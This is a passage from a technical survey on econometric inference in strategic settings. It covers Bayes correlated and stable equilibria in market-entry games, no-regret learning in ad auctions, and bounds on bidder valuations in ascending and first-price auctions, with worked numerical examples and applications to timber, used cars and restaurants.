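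For example, suppose each firm would earn 0.25 alone and lose 0.25 with a rival, and both know this. The mediator is equally likely to recommend entry to both firms, only to firm 1 or only to firm 2. A firm told to enter faces a rival half the time, so it expects to break even and is willing to obey. A firm told to stay out knows that its rival will enter, so it obeys too. Both firms enter together a third of the time, compared with 25% in the mixed equilibrium and up to 100% under rationalizability. They cannot enter together more often than a third of the time, because at least one firm told to enter would then expect a loss.

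The mediator only represents unknown information. Bergemann and Morris proved that the outcomes of Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly those of Bayesian Nash equilibria in which players have some extra information. If we treat each recommendation as a private signal, following it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Conversely, given an equilibrium with any signals, the mediator can tell each player only the action those signals lead to. Since that action was best for every signal that led to it, it is also best on average, so the player obeys.

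An average of two Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium, so the observer can let information and equilibrium selection differ between markets in any way.

To check a candidate parameter value, the observer divides the possible types into a grid and treats each ν(a, ε) as an unknown number. The distribution of types, the obedience inequalities and the observed share of each outcome place linear restrictions on these numbers. The parameter value belongs to the identified set if a linear program finds numbers that satisfy all the restrictions.

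Allowing for extra information can overturn a rejection of correct beliefs. In the second group of markets in the three-group example, firm 2 entered half the time and firm 1 entered 42% of the time, more than the 31% implied by correct beliefs without extra information. In some of these markets, firm 1 would earn 0.25 alone and lose 0.75 with a rival. If it learns in advance about two thirds of firm 2's entries there, firm 2 enters only 25% of the remaining markets, so firm 1 can enter all of those without expecting a loss. If firm 1 has suitable information at each level of profit, correct beliefs are consistent with an entry rate as high as 44%. Firm 1 might therefore have correct beliefs and research its rival more carefully when its own margin is small.

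Bayes correlated equilibrium still requires beliefs to be right on average, which can limit the size of the competition effect δ. In the earlier example with normally distributed profits, both firms entered in 9.5% of markets, and rationalizability put no upper limit on δ. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a firm cannot lose money on average by entering. Each firm enters about 42% of markets. If these are its most profitable markets, its profits before competition average 0.39 across all markets, counting zero for those it does not enter, and otherwise they average less. Competition reduces this average by 0.095δ, so δ cannot exceed about 4.1.

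Variation between markets can narrow such ranges. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni let the variable that affects only one firm's profit vary from −3 to 3 instead of −1 to 1 in simulations, the ranges for the competition effects became five to seven times narrower.

### Supermarkets and shopping malls in Italy

Magnolfi and Roncoroni used the method to find out whether large malls, which usually contain a big grocery store, drive out local supermarkets. They studied 484 local markets in northern and central Italy in 2013.

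Under the assumption that firms knew each other's profits, the data ruled out large competition effects between supermarket groups. Without that assumption, the data no longer ruled out these effects, but did rule out a large effect of malls on supermarkets. Malls therefore seem to hurt a supermarket less than a rival supermarket group does.

The information assumption also changed the policy prediction. Magnolfi and Roncoroni simulated removing the mall from markets that had no other supermarket. Both standard models, one in which firms know each other's profits and one in which they know only their own, predicted that a market would become more likely to have at least two competing supermarket groups. With unknown information, that probability could go up or down.

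### Auctions in which bidders may have extra information

Economists usually infer bidders' valuations by working backwards from an equilibrium bidding rule, which requires them to specify what bidders know. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2021) uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to avoid specifying this in full. It covers private-value auctions, in which each bidder knows at least their own valuation, and common-value auctions, in which the item is worth the same to everyone but bidders may be unsure how much.

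Observed bids can sometimes identify the average value of the item without any assumption about signals. Suppose two bidders compete in many common-value first-price auctions, and the winning bid is always 5. The average value cannot be below 5, because the bidders would lose money. If it were 6, their combined profit would average 1, so one of them would earn at most 0.5. That bidder could earn almost 1 by always bidding just above 5. The same argument rules out any other average above 5, so the average must be exactly 5. An earlier bound by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, based only on certain upward changes in bids, would allow an average of up to 8.75 if values could not exceed 20.

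Real bids are less informative. Syrgkanis and colleagues studied two weeks of auctions for advertising next to Bing search results, covering 13 search terms. They rescaled bids to 0–10 and allowed valuations from 0 to 20. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the average valuation of some of the highest bidders.

| Bidder | Any distribution of valuations | Truncated normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
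| **Keyword 0, bidder 1** | 2.1 to 12.9 | 4.1 to 12.1 |
| **Keyword 0, bidder 3** | 1.1 to 4.6 | 2.0 |
| **Keyword 1, bidder 1** | 4.9 to 7.4 | 6.0 |
| **Keyword 2, bidder 1** | 1.0 to 20.0 | 7.0 to 19.5 |

Assuming that valuations are normally distributed sometimes reduces the interval to a single point. If valuations are not normal, this may be the spurious precision that Andrews and Kwon warn about. To make the calculation manageable, Syrgkanis and colleagues also assume that a bidder's valuation is unrelated to rivals' bids once the observer knows the bidder's own bid. This assumption excludes some information structures the method could otherwise allow.

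They also predicted the revenue from a first-price auction between the top two bidders for a single advertising slot. For keyword 1, revenue would be between 3.8 and 5.2. For keyword 2, it could be almost anything from 0 to 10.

Their second application covers 584 two-bidder auctions of offshore oil leases, in which bids averaged $991 an acre. They assumed a common value drawn from a truncated normal distribution. They found that, before truncation, the distribution's mean could be anywhere from zero to about $4,000 an acre, and its standard deviation from near zero to about $6,000. The common-value model appeared to fit, but they left a formal test to later work. The range narrowed when they assumed that both bidders saw the same estimate of the lease's value and that this estimate could be off by only a limited amount.

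### When firms can see what their rivals did

In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a player may regret an action after seeing what the others did. This is reasonable for sealed bids, but less so for two restaurants on the same street, which see each other's actions every day. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2021) proposes Bayes stable equilibrium for such cases. The mediator announces everyone's action, and each player must still be willing to obey. The obedience inequality must therefore hold for each combination of the others' actions, not just on average.

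In the mediator example, both firms entered a third of the time. This is not a Bayes stable equilibrium, because each firm would see that the other had entered, realize that it was losing money and leave. In entry games where every firm knows its own profits, Bayes stable equilibrium allows exactly the same outcomes as pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because a firm that can see its rival's decision has no use for information about the rival's profits.

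Firms that are unsure of their own profits can also learn from their rivals. Burger King might infer from the presence of a McDonald's that a location attracts many customers. The two chains' decisions are stable. Between 1997 and 2019, a neighbourhood with a McDonald's still had one three years later 95% of the time, and the figure for Burger King was 92%.

The 2022 version of *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* applies both concepts to 54,940 urban neighbourhoods in 2010. The table gives 95% confidence ranges for how much each chain's presence changes the other's profit, in standard deviations of the hidden part of profits. Each row specifies the least that the firms know about the hidden part of their own profits.

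| Minimum information | Concept | Effect on McDonald's | Effect on Burger King |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Bayes correlated | −4.83 to 1.92 | −3.84 to 3.33 |
| **None** | Bayes stable | −1.83 to 1.62 | −1.81 to 1.22 |
| **McDonald's knows its own** | Bayes correlated | −4.85 to −0.17 | −3.98 to 0.72 |
| **McDonald's knows its own** | Bayes stable | −0.89 to −0.14 | −1.19 to −0.25 |
| **Both know their own** | Bayes correlated | −4.85 to −2.11 | −3.38 to −1.03 |
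| **Both know their own** | Bayes stable | No value fits | No value fits |

With no assumption about information, the data do not even show whether the chains help or hurt each other. If McDonald's is assumed to know its own profits, the data show that the chains hurt each other, but only under Bayes stable equilibrium. The assumption about McDonald's is plausible because the company is known for its market research.

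If both chains know their own profits, the data reject Bayes stable equilibrium and therefore pure-strategy Nash play. They do not reject Bayesian Nash play with unknown extra information. The rejection could arise because Burger King is unsure of its profits, because the chains' decisions are not best responses to what they see, or because the assumed linear profit function or normal shocks are wrong.

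Koh measures the overall gain from observable actions by multiplying the lengths of the ranges for all 12 parameters. With no information assumption, the product under Bayes stable equilibrium is 5% of the product under Bayes correlated equilibrium, which corresponds to ranges only about 22% shorter on average. With the assumption about McDonald's, the ratio is close to zero.

The choice of equilibrium concept can change policy predictions. McDonald's had restaurants in 30% of 185 low-income Mississippi neighbourhoods with poor access to healthy food. If every neighbourhood gained a nearby supermarket, the share would fall to 23% or less under Bayes stable equilibrium, but could be anything from 0 to 67% under Bayes correlated equilibrium.

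### Firms that choose how much to learn

Firms may also choose how much information to buy. In Jeong (2025), *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, each firm is initially unsure of its own profits and can buy a signal about them. A more precise signal costs more, so the firm weighs the cost against the risk of a bad decision.

Jeong builds on the theory of rational inattention, in which the best choice of signal leads to a simple formula. If a firm enters with probability q overall and λ is the cost of information, its probability of entering when the expected profit would be v is

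q exp(v/λ) / [q exp(v/λ) + 1 − q].

For example, if q is 0.5 and v is 1, the firm enters 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 98% of the time when λ is 0.25. The formula resembles the one for quantal response equilibrium, but here the mistakes come from limited information about profits.

If a variable affects only one firm's profit, the data determine payoffs and information costs exactly rather than within a range. In an application to American airlines, Jeong finds that low-cost carriers buy less precise information than other airlines and spend less on it. Determining payoffs and costs exactly requires a particular model of how firms buy information and the assumption that firms' hidden profits are independent. Independence is doubtful when two firms consider the same market. In the restaurant data, the estimated correlation between the chains' hidden profits was between 0.42 and 0.91, assuming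 McDonald's knows its own profits.

### Learning and regret

All these models assume that players know the game well enough to reach an equilibrium. In online advertising, as Syrgkanis and colleagues note, bidders may leave their bids to learning algorithms that adjust to past results. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, therefore replace equilibrium with a condition on performance over time. A player has no regret if no single action, used in every round, would have earned more than the player's actual choices did. Allowing an average regret of r, the condition after T rounds is

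(1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢₜ) − uᵢ(aᵢₜ, a₋ᵢₜ)] ≤ r for every fixed action aᵢ′.

Many standard learning algorithms guarantee that average regret approaches zero, whatever the other players do.

Suppose an advertiser's bids bring 40 clicks a day at a total cost of 60. A fixed higher bid would have brought 50 clicks for 100, and a fixed lower bid 30 clicks for 40. If the advertiser has no regret, the 10 clicks the higher bid would have added were worth at most 40, and the 10 clicks the lower bid would have lost were worth at least 20. The value of a click is therefore between 2 and 4. If the advertiser could have a regret of up to 5 a day, the range widens to between 1.5 and 4.5.

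The observer must be able to calculate what other bids would have earned and must assume that the value of a click stayed the same. The observer does not need to know what the advertiser believed or whether rivals were learning too. Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's advertising auctions and found that advertisers typically bid well below their estimated values.

If every player's regret approaches zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide whether to follow a mediator's recommendation before hearing it. In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi extend this result to players with private information and use it to estimate sellers' costs from prices in an online market for used smartphones.

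With only two actions, as in the entry game, hearing the recommendation first makes no difference. Switching to always entering would change a firm's profit only in the rounds when it had stayed out, so the no-regret condition for that switch is the same as the obedience condition for staying out. Likewise, the no-regret condition for switching to never entering is the same as the obedience condition for entering.

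With three or more actions, the no-regret condition can be much weaker. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and always tie, choosing each action a third of the time. Neither has any regret, because always playing the same action would win as often as it lost, which is no better on average than tying. But whenever one plays rock, so does the other, so switching from rock to paper would win. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, let alone a Nash equilibrium.

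Such weak conditions can rule out very little, as the wide ranges for the restaurants and some advertisers show. How much they rule out depends on which alternatives the observer can evaluate. If the advertiser could have gained one more click for 3.2 or saved 2.8 by giving one up, but did neither, the value of a click must be between 2.8 and 3.2. Where the range remains wide, the observer can add assumptions one at a time, as Koh does, to see which of them produce the conclusion.

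Weak conditions also leave fewer alternative explanations for a rejection. If an advertiser did much worse over thousands of auctions than a fixed bid would have done, uncertainty about rivals does not explain the loss, because a standard learning algorithm would have avoided most of it. The observer might still have misjudged the value of a click, or rivals might have changed their own bids if the advertiser had used the fixed bid.

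## Ascending auctions: bounds from two weak rules of behaviour

In an ascending, or English, auction, bidders raise the price until nobody will go higher. The last bidder wins and pays that price. Unlike the advertisers, these bidders can see and answer each other's offers, so researchers can learn a lot about their valuations from simple rules of behaviour. Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, assume only that bidders never bid above their own valuations and never let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat.

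### Why the standard model misreads open auctions

Economists usually analyse these auctions with Milgrom and Weber's (1982) button auction model. The price rises continuously, and each bidder holds down a button to stay in and releases it when the price reaches their valuation. Each losing bidder's final bid then equals their valuation, and the final price equals the second-highest valuation.

In most real auctions, bidders call out whenever they like, and the price moves in jumps. Suppose bidders A, B and C value an item at 100, 80 and 60. C opens at 30, A jumps to 65, B offers 75, A offers 82 and the bidding stops. An observer who assumed a button auction would put C's valuation at 30, half its true value. If the smallest allowed raise is 1, Haile and Tamer's rules imply only that A's valuation is at least 82, B's is between 75 and 83, and C's is between 30 and 83, all of which is true.

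Haile and Tamer simulated 200 auctions with six bidders and a minimum raise of 5%. When they treated losing bids as valuations, the true distribution of valuations lay outside the 90% confidence bands over most of its range, even though nobody made jump bids. Assuming only that the winning bid equals the second-highest valuation worked better, but could still give poor results when bidders made jump bids. Economists still make that assumption, for example in *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions* (2025).

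The two rules hold in the usual equilibrium of the button auction, but they also allow jump bids, participants who never bid, and bidders who stop at a lower price than rivals with lower valuations. The rules do not require bidders to have correct beliefs about their rivals. Rationalizability alone does not imply the rules, because bidders who are certain that a rival will top any offer expect to lose nothing by bidding above their valuation or by not bidding. In most models of these auctions, the rules follow if bidders also avoid strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

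Bidders may still break the second rule if each bid is costly, or if an online auction closes at a fixed time and a last-second bid leaves no time to respond. Sealed bids give no chance to respond, so economists have to bound them in other ways, such as by assuming level-k rationality.

### From bids to bounds on valuations

Haile and Tamer assume that all bidders draw their valuations independently from the same distribution. Let F(v) be the share of valuations at or below v, and let a bidder's bid be the highest price that bidder offered.

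If no bidder lets a rival win at a price they are willing to beat, the second-highest valuation is at most the winning bid plus the minimum increment. If no bidder bids above their own valuation, the ith-lowest bid is at most the ith-lowest valuation. This holds even if bidders rank differently by bid than by valuation, because the i bidders with the lowest valuations must all bid at or below the ith-lowest valuation.

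The bids therefore give limits on how often each ranked valuation falls at or below v. To turn these into limits on F(v), the observer uses the fact that, with n independent bidders,

P(ith-lowest valuation ≤ v) = Σ (n choose j) F(v)ʲ [1 − F(v)]ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from j = i to j = n. The right-hand side adds up the chances that exactly i, i + 1 or more of the valuations are at or below v. It rises with F(v), so each limit on the left gives a limit on F(v).

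With two bidders, the lower valuation is at or below v unless both valuations are above it, which happens with probability (1 − F(v))². Suppose the winning bid plus the increment is at most v in 51% of auctions. The lower valuation must then be at or below v at least that often, so

1 − (1 − F(v))² ≥ 0.51, which gives F(v) ≥ 0.30.

Suppose also that the lower bid is at most v in 75% of auctions. The lower valuation cannot be at or below v more often than the lower bid is, so

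1 − (1 − F(v))² ≤ 0.75, which gives F(v) ≤ 0.50.

Between 30% and 50% of valuations are therefore at or below v. The winning bids give another upper limit, since both valuations can be at or below v only if both bids are too. Here that limit is at least √0.51, or 71%, which is looser than the 50% already found. The observer repeats the calculation at every price, and for every number of bidders if that number varies, and keeps the tightest limits.

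If bidders behave as in a button auction, the two highest bids both equal the second-highest valuation. The upper and lower bounds then coincide, so the observer loses nothing by making only the weaker assumptions. A gap too large to be sampling error is evidence against the button auction.

### When the bounds cross

If the lower bound on F(v) is above the upper bound at some price, no distribution of valuations fits the data and the model is false. This can happen even when every bidder follows both rules, because their valuations may not be independent. Suppose three bidders always share the same valuation, which is at or below v in half of all auctions, and all bid up to it. The winning bid and the lowest bid are then both at most v half the time. If valuations were independent, the winning bid would imply that F(v) is at least 50%, while the lowest bid would imply that it is at most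 21%.

If the bounds cross, we can therefore reject the joint hypothesis of the two rules, independence and symmetry. Haile and Tamer found that correlation between valuations could make the bounds cross, both in simulations and in real data. They suggested basing a test on such crossings but did not develop one. The bounds can never cross if every auction has only two bidders, so the test would need some auctions with more than two.

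It would also have to allow for sampling error, which can make estimated bounds cross even when the model is correct, as with the cash machines. In simulations, the bounds crossed over a noticeable range in 16% to 33% of experiments. Haile and Tamer reduced this share to at most 3% by replacing the tightest limit with a weighted average of the limits that gives the most weight to the tightest ones.

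### Timber auctions and the reserve price

Haile and Tamer applied the method to timber auctions that the US Forest Service held in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. They used contracts of a year or less in which the buyer paid for the timber actually cut. This left bidders little reason to disagree about how much timber a tract contained. Their main estimates use auctions with three to eight bidders and compare tracts with similar costs, selling values and other characteristics. When they grouped less similar tracts, the bounds crossed.

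Forest Service officials said that jump bids were common. The median gap between the two highest bids was $309, more than ten times the usual minimum increment. But this gap was small relative to the median winning bid of $55,623, so the bounds on the distribution of valuations were tight.

The distribution matters for setting the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. A higher reserve raises revenue when only one bidder is willing to pay it, but makes it more likely that nobody will bid. Under standard conditions, the most profitable reserve is the price p that maximizes

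(p − c)[1 − F(p)],

where c is the seller's cost. This is also the best price to offer a single buyer, so it does not depend on the number of bidders.

Bounds on F put an upper and a lower limit on this profit at every reserve price. The observer can rule out a reserve price as optimal if its highest possible profit is below the profit that another reserve price guarantees. For example, suppose c is zero and at least half of valuations are above 60. A price of 60 then earns at least 30 on average. A price below 30 would earn less than that even if the buyer always accepted, so it cannot be optimal.

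The table gives the results for four possible costs, in 1983 dollars per thousand board feet of timber. The last two columns show what would happen if the Forest Service used the lowest reserve in each range.

| Cost | Range for the best reserve | Change in profit | Tracts unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$20** | $62 to $110 | −$2.78 to +$6.96 | 0% to 2% |
| **$40** | $75 to $110 | −$0.61 to +$7.64 | 3% to 5% |
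| **$60** | $86 to $121 | +$1.92 to +$9.23 | 7% to 12% |
| **$80** | $98 to $126 | +$7.63 to +$13.65 | 13% to 24% |

The actual reserve averaged about $54, which is below every range. The ranges are wide even though the bounds on valuations are tight, because quite different reserves yield similar profits. The Forest Service was not trying to maximize profit, and its policy was to sell at least 85% of the timber it offered. Haile and Tamer estimate that it could have nearly doubled the reserve before more than 15% of tracts went unsold.

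### Correlated valuations

These conclusions depend on the bidders' valuations being independent. In the two-bidder example, the lower valuation is at or below v in 51% to 75% of auctions. If the valuations are independent, F(v) is between 30% and 50%. If the bidders always have the same valuation, F(v) is between 51% and 75%, which does not overlap with the first range.

Aradillas-López, Gandhi and Quint (2013), in *Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions With Correlated Private Values*, avoid this problem by not estimating F. The seller's profit and the bidders' gains depend only on the distributions of the highest and second-highest valuations. They assume that the price equals the second-highest valuation unless the reserve is higher, so only the distribution of the highest valuation remains unknown. This assumption is more restrictive about bidding than Haile and Tamer's,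 but the method allows valuations to be correlated.

If the second-highest of two valuations is at or below v in 75% of auctions, the share of auctions in which the highest is also at or below v is between 25% and 75%. It is 25% if valuations are independent and 75% if they are always equal. Negative correlation could take the share below 25%, but the method rules this out.

Auctions with more bidders can narrow the range if valuations do not depend on how many people bid. Imagine removing one of three bidders at random. One time in three, this removes the bidder with the highest valuation and leaves the second-highest valuation on top. Otherwise the highest valuation stays on top. Writing H₂ and H₃ for the probabilities that the highest of two and of three valuations is at or below v, and S₃ for the probability that the second-highest of three is, we get

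H₂ = ⅓S₃ + ⅔H₃.

Suppose the price is at most v in half of three-bidder auctions, so S₃ is 50%. H₃ is then between 12.5% and 50%, and the range for H₂ narrows from 25–75% to 25–50%. Auctions with more than three bidders narrow it further.

In Forest Service timber auctions, Aradillas-López and colleagues found that valuations were correlated even after accounting for many tract characteristics. As a result, expected profit and the best reserve price were substantially lower than estimates that assume independence. A reserve raises the price only when exactly one bidder is willing to pay it, which happens less often when valuations are correlated. Haile and Tamer's ranges may therefore overstate how much the Forest Service should have raised its reserves.

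### Bidders of different types

Timber bidders also differ predictably, because sawmills can process timber themselves and usually value it more than logging companies do. *Ascending auctions with bidder asymmetries* (Coey, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) proves that the bounds of Aradillas-López and colleagues can remain valid when bidders differ, even if the observer cannot tell which type each bidder is.

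If the observer does know, the bounds usually become tighter. Suppose half of all auctions attract two bidders who value the item at 1, and the other half two who value it at 0. For any price between 0 and 1, the second-highest valuation is at or below that price in half of the auctions. An observer who ignored the types could conclude only that the highest valuation is at or below that price at least 8.6% of the time. An observer who looked at each kind of auction separately would find that the true figure is 50%.

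Coey and colleagues used 1,248 timber auctions held in California between 1982 and 1989. With an assumed cost of $50 and five bidders, the range for the best reserve price was $61 to $214 if they ignored the types and $61 to $178 if they used them. Both ranges are much wider than Haile and Tamer's for similar costs, although the auctions come from a different state.

The method requires that the mix of mills and loggers not change with the number of bidders. A test using the share of loggers did not reject this condition. But three of the four economists had studied the same data earlier and, when they pooled mills and loggers, rejected the hypothesis that valuations do not depend on the number of bidders. They did not reject it for auctions with only loggers. If valuations rise with the number of bidders, the upper limits on profit still hold but the lower limits may not.

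### Sharper bounds and hidden quality

Haile and Tamer did not know whether their bounds were sharp. Chesher and Rosen later used random sets to show that they are not. The original bounds limit the level of F at each price separately, but the two rules also restrict how F can rise between prices.

With two bidders and no minimum increment, the lower valuation always lies between the two bids. In the earlier example, F is between 30% and 50% at price v. Suppose that in another 10% of auctions, both bids fall between v and some higher price w, and that no other bids fall in that range. Then F is between 38% and 61% at w. A distribution that stays at 40% from v to w satisfies the bounds at both prices, but it is impossible because the lower valuation must fall between v and w in at least 10% of auctions. If F is 40% at v, it must be at least 49% at w.

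Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity*, keep both rules but drop independence. This allows for a feature of the item that all bidders can see but the observer cannot, such as the quality of the timber. If the feature adds the same amount to every valuation, it cancels out when the observer compares bidders within an auction. The gap between the second-highest valuation and any lower one is at most the winning bid minus the bid of the same rank as that lower valuation. In the example with A, B and C, the winning bid exceeds the lowest bid by 52, so the two lower valuations can differ by at most 52 (or 53 with the increment of 1); they actually differ by 20.

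Chesher and Rosen also bound the effects of observed characteristics on valuations. In 10,000 simulated auctions with correlated valuations, two characteristics had true effects of −1 and 1. The estimated ranges were −1.25 to −0.81 and 0.83 to 1.23.

### Auctions held one after another

All these methods treat each auction separately. Suppose a dealer needs one car and values the current one at 100. The dealer may still let a rival win it for 80, because a similar car is coming up later and might sell for 70. An observer who assumed that bidders never let a rival win at a price below their own value would wrongly conclude that the dealer valued the car at about 80 or less.

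*Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (Kim, Kim and Pal, 2026) replaces that rule with one based on opportunity cost. It assumes that bidders who lose an auction expect to gain at least as much from later auctions as they would have gained by winning that one. It keeps the assumption that bidders never bid above their valuations.

In their model, a bidder's valuation of a car is φθ, where φ measures the car's quality and θ is how much this bidder will pay relative to others. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the qualities of the current car and the next one, b the winning bid and Δ the minimum increment. If quality falls from each car to the next, the best a waiting bidder can hope for is to get the next car for nothing, which would be worth φ₂θ. A losing bidder must therefore satisfy

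φ₁θ − (b + Δ) ≤ φ₂θ, and so θ ≤ (b + Δ)/(φ₁ − φ₂).

Suppose φ₁ is 100, φ₂ is 60 and winning the current car would have cost 80. Then θ is at most 2, whereas Haile and Tamer's rule would give a limit of 0.8. If φ₂ were 95, the limit would rise to 16, which is almost uninformative. With φ₂ back at 60, an opening price of 30 for the next car lowers the limit from 2 to 1.25, under a further condition on the cars that follow. No car follows the last one of the day, so Haile and Tamer's rule applies to it.

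When the number of bidders varies, Haile and Tamer combine auctions with similar numbers of bidders, which can leave out much of the data. Kim and colleagues instead use all the auctions at once. For the upper bound, they find the F(v) at which the predicted probability, calculated for each auction's number of bidders and averaged across auctions, equals the observed share of auctions in which the second-highest bid, adjusted for quality, is at most v. Suppose half the auctions have two bidders, half have three, and the observed share is 62.5%. If F(v) is 50%, the predicted probabilities are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%, so the upper bound is 50%. The lower bound uses the opportunity-cost limit in place of the second-highest bid.

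In simulations of successive auctions, Haile and Tamer's bounds crossed for much of the range of valuations, as expected when one of the rules fails. Kim and colleagues then applied their method to 43,165 used cars that dealers bought at a South Korean auction house in 2001 and 2002. The house auctioned several hundred cars a day, one after another. The gap between the bounds, averaged over all prices, was 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the type of car.

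These narrow bounds rely on treating the next car as the dealer's relevant alternative. When Kim and colleagues allowed dealers to wait for the best car still to come, they lost information mainly about low valuations. They also had to estimate the number of bidders by counting the dealers who won at least one car of that type that day. To measure the effect of waiting on prices, they added an equilibrium model of two successive auctions. It implies that the certainty of another auction lowers revenue from the first by 8% to 11%.

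Their other application covers 10,811 auctions on Cars and Bids, an American website where new listings appear continuously, so there is no last auction. The average gap between the bounds was 12 to 18 points. Because the website identifies bidders, Kim and colleagues could also use each person's highest quality-adjusted bid across all the auctions they bid in to compute an upper bound on the distribution. This bound does not depend on the number of bidders, and it crossed the lower bound at many prices.

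Kim and colleagues suspect that the error is in the number of bidders. A typical auction had 14, but many made only low offers and may never have been serious competitors. The second-highest of 14 valuations tends to be higher than the second-highest of eight, so counting too many bidders makes the valuations behind a given price look too low. When they roughly halved the count, the crossing almost disappeared and the average gap widened to between 15 and 29 points.

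## First-price auctions: testing equilibrium and rationalizable bidding

Bidders in a first-price auction submit sealed bids, so they cannot respond when a rival is about to win cheaply, as Haile and Tamer assume bidders do in ascending auctions. The winner pays their own bid, so bidders profit only if they shade their bids, meaning they bid less than the item is worth to them. How much to shade depends on what they expect rivals to bid. In equilibrium those expectations are correct, which lets an observer infer valuations from bids.

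### Working backwards from bids to valuations

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) developed this approach in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of first-price auctions*. Suppose N bidders draw their valuations independently from the same distribution, and each knows only their own. They are also risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, and let g(b) be the density of bids, the rate at which G rises. A bidder with valuation v who bids b beats all N − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ᴺ⁻¹, and so expects to earn

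(v − b)G(b)ᴺ⁻¹.

A slightly higher bid improves the chance of winning but reduces the profit from a win. At the best bid, the two effects cancel out, so

(v − b)(N − 1)g(b) = G(b), and therefore v = b + G(b)/[(N − 1)g(b)].

The observer can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the bids. For example, if two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their valuation in equilibrium. Bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. The formula gives v = 2b, which is correct.

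The formula gives an implied valuation for any bid, even if the bidders are not in equilibrium. But in equilibrium, a bidder with a higher valuation bids more, so the implied valuations must rise with the bids. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, the only other requirement is that the bids are independent and have the same distribution. If the bids meet both requirements, they are an equilibrium for some distribution of valuations.

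In the following example with two bidders, the implied valuations fall.

| Bid | Share of bids at or below it | Density | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4/0.4 = 1.4 |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 |

A bidder with a valuation of 1.4 would expect to earn 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 by bidding 0.4, but 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 by bidding 0.5. The formula accounts only for small changes to a bid, which gain little around 0.4 because few rivals bid close to that amount. The fall in implied valuations shows that a larger change would have increased the bidder's expected earnings.

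### Testing whether implied valuations rise

Density estimates are noisy, so implied valuations can seem to fall by chance. Liu and Vuong (2021), in *Nonparametric tests for monotonicity of strategies in games of incomplete information*, avoid estimating the density by using a running total of the implied valuations, constructed so that it must form a concave curve in equilibrium. Their statistic measures the gap between the estimated curve and the lowest concave curve that never goes below it.

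Hsu and colleagues instead compare averages over intervals. They divide the range of bids into two equal intervals, then three, then four and so on. In each division, the average implied valuation must be at least as high in an upper interval as in a lower one. Let W be the share of bids in an interval and M that share multiplied by their average implied valuation. For a lower interval L and an upper interval U, the condition is

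M(L)W(U) − M(U)W(L) ≤ 0.

There are infinitely many of these moment inequalities. Together they are equivalent to the original condition, except that they also allow implied valuations to stay flat. The observer can calculate M from averages of the bids, without estimating a density.

With two bidders, the average implied valuation in an interval is the valuation at which a bidder would be indifferent between bidding at its two ends. Suppose 36% of bids in the example are at or below 0.3. A bidder with a valuation of 1.3 is then indifferent between bidding 0.3 and 0.4, and a bidder with a valuation of 0.9 is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.5. Anyone with a valuation below 1.3 prefers 0.3 to 0.4, and anyone above 0.9 prefers 0.5 to 0.4, so nobody should bid 0.4. The inequality fails, since 0.052 × 0.10 − 0.090 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

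The test statistic is the usual sum of squared violations, with less weight on finer divisions. Hsu and colleagues stop dividing when the smallest intervals would contain about 20 bids. To find the critical value, they resample whole auctions and use generalized moment selection to discount inequalities that are far from binding.

The simulated auctions had two bidders, and the tests used the 10% significance level. Each row of the table shows how implied valuations change as bids rise.

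| Implied valuations | 100 auctions | 250 auctions | 500 auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always rise** | 0.4% rejected | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| **Rise to 2.25, then fall to 2.00** | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| **Rise to 2.00, then fall to 1.50** | 31% | 52% | 75% |
| **Rise to 1.89, then fall to 1.25** | 69% | 94% | 100% |

The test reliably detects large violations, but even with 500 auctions it almost never detects the smallest one, which affects the top 18% of bids.

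The test can also reject equilibrium because the auctions differ in ways that bidders can see but the observer cannot. Hsu and colleagues argue that their inequalities remain valid in this case, but the inequalities can fail when the hidden feature shifts the whole range of bids. Suppose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in half of the auctions and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the rest. With two bidders in equilibrium, bids run from 0 to 0.5 in the first group and from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second. An observer who pooled all the auctions would calculate an average implied valuation of 0.9 for bids between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 0.7 for bids between 0.5 and 0.6.

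Similar problems can arise when bidders must bid in fixed steps, because bids pile up at those amounts and the formula no longer holds exactly. *Testing Equilibrium Behaviour At First-Price, Sealed-Bid Auctions With Discrete Bid Increments* works out what equilibrium implies in that case.

### Contests and quantity competition

Hsu and colleagues extend the method to other games in which a player's type v determines how much they value a prize or some other benefit. Let P(b) be the benefit a player can expect from action b, and T(b) the expected cost. The player chooses b to maximize vP(b) − T(b), so

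v = T′(b)/P′(b),

where the primes denote rates of change. The auction formula is the special case in which P is the probability of winning and T is the expected payment.

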